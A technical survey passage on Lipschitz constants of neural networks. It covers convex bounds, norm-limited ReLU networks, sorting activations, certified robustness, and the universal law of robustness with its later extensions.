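*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) replaces the product by a convex problem. Between any two inputs to the network, a ReLU neuron's output changes by some fraction, between 0 and 1, of the change in the neuron's own input. If its input changes by $a_j$ and its output by $b_j$, then $b_j(a_j-b_j)\ge0$. For a network with one hidden layer, outer weights $\alpha_j$ and a change $\delta$ in the network's input, the method looks for the smallest $\rho$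 such that, for some weights $\lambda_j\ge0$,

$$\Big(\sum_j\alpha_jb_j\Big)^2+2\sum_j\lambda_j\,b_j(a_j-b_j)\;\le\;\rho\,\|\delta\|^2$$

for all $\delta$ and all numbers $b_j$. The second sum is never negative for a real network, so the squared change in the output is at most $\rho\|\delta\|^2$, and $\sqrt\rho$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

For $|x|$, changing the input by $t$ changes the two neurons' inputs by $t$ and $-t$. With $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, the left side equals $t^2-(t-b_1+b_2)^2$, which is at most $t^2$. So the inequality holds with $\rho=1$, and the bound equals the true Lipschitz constant.

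The method does not use the neurons' biases, so its bound can be loose. The next table compares three networks, the last two of which differ only in their biases.

| Function | True constant | Product of layer norms | Convex bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $\max(x-1,0)-\max(-x-1,0)$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $\max(x+1,0)-\max(-x+1,0)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the second network the two neurons are never on together, and in the third they are both on between −1 and 1. Any bound computed from the weights alone must be at least 2 for both networks. The 2019 paper reports bounds almost equal to the true constant for networks trained on MNIST, so the loose bound in the second row may not be typical.

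### Convex training of shallow networks

Since the convex bound depends on the weights, one can add $\rho$ to the training error as a penalty and train the weights while computing the bound. This joint problem is no longer convex. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, recover convexity for networks with one hidden layer by fixing the outer weights, the numbers $\lambda_j$, and the set of training examples that activate each neuron. The predictions on the training data are then linear in the remaining weights.

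The method takes its fixed quantities from a network that has already been trained in some other way. Because this network is itself a candidate solution, the result never has a higher penalised training error than the original. Repeating the step with updated quantities lowers the error further or leaves it unchanged. On regression data, Yin and Lesage-Landry reached lower penalised errors than existing methods, and on some data sets the new networks were both more accurate and more robust to projected gradient attacks.

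The solution is optimal only among networks with the same on/off lists and outer weights as the starting network. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the rank of the data, so trying them all is impractical. The guarantee also covers only the penalised training error, not accuracy on new data.

### Enforcing a limit layer by layer

The usual approach for deep networks is to limit each layer's Lipschitz constant. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) caps each layer's norm and projects the weights back to the permitted set during training. The norms take little computation. In the maximum norm, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. For the Euclidean norm, repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose gives the value. The caps multiply across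 layers, so ten layers with a cap of 2 allow the product of their norms to reach 1,024.

Gouk and colleagues found that their method was not competitive as the only regulariser but improved accuracy when combined with the usual ones, especially with little training data. These results concern ordinary accuracy, and a network with a product of 1,024 may still have almost no certified robustness.

An attention layer, the central component of transformers, replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all the elements. The weights depend exponentially on products of elements. For example, take a sequence of two numbers, $a$ and 10, where the weights for the first position are proportional to $e^{a\cdot a}$ and $e^{a\cdot10}$. At $a=0$ the weights are equal and the output is 5. A small change in $a$ then changes the output 25.5 times as much, mostly because it shifts the weights.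 If the second number is 100, the factor is about 2,500. The factor grows without limit as the second number increases, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all sequences. A Lipschitz-bounded transformer therefore has to keep the elements within a fixed range or use another form of attention.

### What norm-limited ReLU networks cannot represent

In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) ask which functions a network can represent when the product of its layer norms is at most $k$. For the maximum norm, they score a function by following its slope along a straight line through the input space and adding the total amount by which the slope changes to its absolute values at the two far ends. A linear function with slope 1 has a score of 2. So does a single ReLU neuron, because its slope changes by 1 and equals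 1 at one end. Passing a function through a ReLU never raises its score, and the score of a weighted sum of functions is at most the weighted sum of their scores. A network with product $k$ therefore has a score of at most $2k$.

The absolute value scores 4 because its slope changes by 2 and has magnitude 1 at both ends. No ReLU network of any depth can therefore compute it with a product below 2. A sine wave has the same Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope changes by a total of 4 in every period, so a close approximation over ten periods needs a product of at least 20.

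Huster and colleagues extend the limit to the Euclidean norm using an inequality between matrix norms that does not hold in general. For example, a column of two ones has Euclidean norm $\sqrt2$ and maximum norm 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives a valid proof for the Euclidean norm. If every layer has norm at most 1, the slope can equal 1 only if no layer shortens the gradient. A ReLU that switches off removes part of the gradient, so a network with slope 1 almost everywhere must be linear. The same holds for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, never decreases and has Lipschitz constant at most 1.

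This limit affects trained networks. Anil and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST with every weight matrix constrained so that the network's Lipschitz constant was at most 10. Its steepest slope on the training data was closer to 8. Training had also made many neurons positive most of the time, because this keeps the gradient from shrinking. In the worst case, about 10 per cent of them were positive for every image and so contributed no nonlinearity.

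### Sorting activations

To avoid the loss, Anil and colleagues replace the ReLU with an activation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, called MaxMin, the values $a$ and $b$ become $\max(a,b)$ and $\min(a,b)$. Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. MaxMin also gives the absolute value, because it turns $x$ and $-x$ into $|x|$ and $-|x|$. In a two-layer network with weights $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ in both layers, each layer has Euclidean norm 1 and the output is exactly $|x|$.

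They prove that MaxMin networks can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded region, if the first weight matrix has norm 1 from the input norm to the maximum norm and the others have maximum norm 1. The proof rests on a version of a classical theorem by Stone and Weierstrass, for which the class must have two properties:

1. For any two inputs, it can match any two target values that differ by no more than the distance between the inputs. A linear function does this.
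2. If it contains two functions, it also contains their maximum and minimum. Placing the two networks side by side and sorting their outputs gives both.

Stacking two matrices of norm 1 vertically leaves the maximum norm at 1 but can raise the Euclidean norm to $\sqrt2$. The proof therefore does not cover networks whose weight matrices all have Euclidean norm 1, and Anil and colleagues left that case open. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves universality for another architecture, residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. A width of $d+3$ is enough for $d$ inputs.

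Anil and colleagues tested how close trained networks come to the best function on a problem where that function is known. They trained networks with Lipschitz constant 1 to separate two distributions as far as possible. The best function is a cone, which achieves a separation of 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
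| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra depth barely helps the ReLU networks. In a second test, on MNIST with a Lipschitz limit of 1,000 in the maximum norm, MaxMin networks were more accurate than ReLU networks, both on clean images and under attack, without adversarial training.

The paper's certified accuracies for these networks may be too high. It counts an image as safe against changes of size $\epsilon$ if the correct score leads by more than $K\epsilon/2$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz limit. But the correct score can fall by $K\epsilon$ while another rises by $K\epsilon$, so the lead has to exceed $2K\epsilon$. With $K=1{,}000$ and a lead of 100, the correct radius is 0.05, but the printed condition gives 0.2.

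### A limited slope still allows any decision boundary

Huster and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz-based defences have representational limits. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that this does not hold for classification. If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, dividing its scores by $L$ gives a network with constant 1 that makes the same prediction on every input, and so has the same accuracy and the same adversarial examples.

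Both arguments are correct, because the norm limit does not restrict which boundaries the network can represent, but it does weaken the certificate. A ReLU network with a norm product of 1 can represent $\tfrac12|x|-\tfrac12$, which has the same boundary as $|x|-1$. At $x=3$ the true distance to the boundary is 2, which $|x|-1$ certifies in full, while $\tfrac12|x|-\tfrac12$ certifies only 1. For the sine wave over ten periods, the certificate would be about 20 times too small.

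The best certificates come from the signed distance function, which equals the distance to the decision boundary on one side and minus that distance on the other. It has Lipschitz constant 1 for every boundary, and its certified radius is exact at every input. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with sorting activations and constant 1 to closely fit the signed distance to a nearly fractal curve. Another such network reached 99.96 per cent training accuracy on random labels for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Limiting the Lipschitz constant alone therefore does not prevent a network from memorising noise, because the scores can be as small as necessary.

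### How the loss sets the trade-off

The training loss determines how large the scores have to be. Béthune and colleagues use the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\tau y v(x)})$, in which the score $v(x)$ is multiplied by a temperature $\tau$. Since $\tau v$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\tau$, choosing the temperature is the same as choosing the Lipschitz limit.

Suppose two training examples with opposite labels are 0.5 apart. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 can at best give them scores of ±0.25. At temperature $\tau=1$, this lowers the loss only from 0.69, its value for a score of 0, to 0.58, so training only weakly favours separating them. At $\tau=100$ the loss is practically zero. With a suitable temperature, a small convolutional network with constant 1 reached 88.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy reported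 for such networks to the default $\tau=1$. The same reasoning applies to the kernel machines of Cranko and colleagues, where a limit of 100 with the ordinary hinge loss is equivalent to a limit of 1 with a margin of 0.01.

At very low temperatures the loss is almost linear in the score, so training maximises the average of $y\,v(x)$, which counts the certified radius as positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. The function that maximises this average can be a poor classifier. For example, suppose the two classes are equally common, class +1 has 60 per cent of its mass at 0 and 40 per cent at 2, and class −1 has half at 1 and half at 3.

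| Function with constant 1 | Scores at 0, 1, 2, 3 | Average of $y\,v(x)$ | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, $0.5-x$ | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Zigzag | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

A low temperature favours the line and a high one the zigzag. Béthune and colleagues prove that the maximiser's error rate can be arbitrarily close to one half even when the classes do not overlap. On CIFAR-10, changing the temperature or the margin of the hinge loss trades a network's accuracy against its robustness.

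The data would permit much more robustness than this curve shows. Huster and colleagues prove that if examples of different classes are more than $c$ apart, some function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ classifies them all correctly with a certified radius of $c/2$. On CIFAR-10, 95 per cent of the images are at least 0.392 from any image of another class in the maximum norm. So some classifier is certifiably robust on these images to changes of 0.196 per pixel, or 50 of 255 grey levels. The function built in the proof places a small cone on every image and would generalise badly.

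The networks that Huster and colleagues trained on MNIST, with a penalty on the product of norms, fell far short of the corresponding limit. Certificates were about as weak on training images as on test images, and adding layers or training longer hardly improved them. This pattern indicates underfitting, which is consistent with the limited expressiveness of norm-limited ReLU networks. But the cone construction also has to store every image, which takes $n(d+1)$ numbers for $n$ images with $d$ inputs.

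### The law of robustness

A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, implies that smooth fits of noisy data need about this many numbers. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions better than the noise level allows, then, up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is at least of the order of

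$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label given the input, and the mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$. The theorem has three main assumptions:

1. The predictor depends smoothly on its $p$ parameters, and their size grows at most polynomially with $n$ and $d$.
2. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise, so $\sigma^2>0$.
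3. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ rarely differs from its average by much more than $L/\sqrt d$. A mixture of not too many such distributions is also allowed.

Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 satisfy the third assumption. In 784 dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 typically varies by only about $1/28\approx0.04$ over these points, although its values at opposite points could differ by 2.

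The proof first shows that a function $v$ whose training error is below the noise level $\sigma^2$ must correlate with the noise. Each label is $y_i=g(x_i)+z_i$, where $g(x_i)$ is the average label at $x_i$ and $z_i$ is noise. If the training error of $v$ is $\epsilon$ below $\sigma^2$, then with high probability the average of $v(x_i)z_i$ over the training examples is at least $\epsilon/4$.

If a predictor $v$ is chosen before the data are drawn, its values vary by about $L/\sqrt d$, by isoperimetry. The noise has mean zero, so the products $v(x_i)z_i$ largely cancel, and their average exceeds the threshold with probability at most about $e^{-\epsilon^2nd/(CL^2)}$ for some constant $C$. A class of $N$ predictors can therefore contain a successful one with reasonable probability only if $\log N$ is at least about $\epsilon^2nd/(CL^2)$. A smooth class with $p$ parameters behaves like a finite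 class with $\log N$ of about $p$, up to logarithmic factors, so substituting $p$ for $\log N$ and solving for $L$ gives the law.

The rate is the best possible. A sum of bumps, one centred on each example, fits any labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant and uses $n(d+1)$ parameters. With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs to $p/n$ dimensions, but this brings the points closer together and raises the Lipschitz constant to the order of $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

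Whatever its Lipschitz constant, a network needs at least about $n\epsilon^2$ parameters to fit the data below the noise level. With between that number and $nd$ parameters, it can memorise noise only if its Lipschitz constant is large, so regularisation that keeps the constant well below $\sqrt{nd/p}$ prevents memorising. Bubeck and Sellke use the same argument to derive a generalisation bound with a capacity term of about $L\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, compared with the classical $\sqrt{p/n}$. With a million parameters and 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, the classical term is 4.1, which is too large to be useful, while the new one is 0.15 for $L=1$, leaving out constants and logarithms.

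### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with published experiments on adversarial training. On MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached 95 per cent at about 3 million. The law predicts that a smooth fit needs about $nd$ parameters. How well this matches the experiments depends on the dimension used for $d$, since images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

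| Data | Examples | Assumed dimension | nd |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all pixels | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million |
| MNIST, effective dimension | 60,000 | 15 to 150 | 0.9 to 9 million |
| Full ImageNet, all pixel values | 14 million | 200,000 | 2.8 trillion |
| Full ImageNet, a hundredth of that dimension | 14 million | 2,000 | 28 billion |
| ImageNet with 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 2,000 | 2.6 billion |
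| ImageNet with 1,000 classes, measured effective dimension | 1.28 million | 40 | 51 million |

The second row is close to the MNIST experiments, much closer than the classical rule of one parameter per example. Bubeck and Sellke estimate from the fourth row that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas networks trained for robustness in 2021 had at most about a billion. They suggest that robust models might not exist yet simply because networks are too small.

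The last two rows weaken this suggestion. Researchers usually train robust networks on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which has about a tenth of the images. Bubeck and Sellke cite a study that estimates ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, and at that value the networks of 2021 were already larger than $nd$. They warn that data confined to a small region behave as if they had a higher dimension, so 40 may be too low. But as long as estimates of $nd$ differ by a factor of several hundred, we cannot tell from the law whether size limits robustness on photographs.

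They call the comparison highly speculative for other reasons too. The experiments measure accuracy on new images under attacks bounded in the maximum norm, while the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. The noise level of MNIST is also unclear, and they guess it corresponds to an error of a few per cent.

Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version of the law with every constant explicit. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{nd/p}$ multiplied by at most $\epsilon/512$. For MNIST, with $d$ counting every pixel, this bound exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than 50 parameters, even in the most favourable case. Any function that gives opposite labels to two points on a sphere of radius 1 already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so the bound adds nothing for larger models. Peter did not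 try to optimise the constants, so the law shows how the Lipschitz constant scales with model size but does not give a useful bound for a particular network.

### Which assumptions matter

The limit on parameter size is necessary for networks with three layers. Bubeck and Sellke construct such a network with a single adjustable parameter, which selects a function from a list so long that some function on it fits most of any set of random labels with a moderate slope. For two layers the limit is unnecessary, at least for piecewise linear activations such as the ReLU. In July 2026, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* proved the original conjecture for these networks up to a logarithmic factor.

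Depth has a smaller effect. For a network with $D$ layers the proven bound falls to the order of $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, but the factor $D$ nearly disappears if the product of the layer norms grows at most polynomially. Training a large network and then compressing it does not avoid the law, because $p$ then counts only the compressed network's nonzero weights. The law does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

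Isoperimetry is the hardest assumption to check for images. Bubeck and Sellke point out that many curved surfaces satisfy it with their own, lower dimension, but they do not test it on image data. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption and allow any distribution on a bounded region. They obtain a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$. They also prove a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds for any number of parameters. For 60,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is about 3 in ten dimensions and 1.01 in 784.

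Peter shows that the original rate holds under weaker forms of isoperimetry. Exponential concentration, under which large deviations are rare but not as rare as for a Gaussian, suffices if $n$ is at least a small fraction of $p$, up to logarithms. The rate also holds if the examples form a Markov chain, in which each input depends on the previous one, provided that the influence of earlier inputs fades quickly enough. For predictors with several outputs, the same lower bound applies to the square root of the sum of the outputs' squared Lipschitz constants.

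The law gives only a lower bound, so a large network is not necessarily smooth. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified models of neural networks. The first trains only the last layer, on top of random features, and its solution remains sensitive to small changes however large the network is. The second approximates the training of all layers, and its solution becomes robust once $p$ reaches about $nd$, if the activation function is symmetric around 0.

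The law is also specific to regression. In classification, dividing the scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers the Lipschitz constant without changing any prediction, so a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant implies nothing directly about accuracy or adversarial examples. Peter describes a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues that uses the expected distance to the decision boundary instead. For a classifier that fits all $n$ examples and comes from a finite class of $N$ classifiers with $\log N=p\ge n$, this distance is at most of the order of $p/(n\sqrt d)$. More parameters again permit more robustness, but the bound on the distance grows in proportion to $p$, whereas the bound on the Lipschitz constant in the regression law falls only as $1/\sqrt p$.
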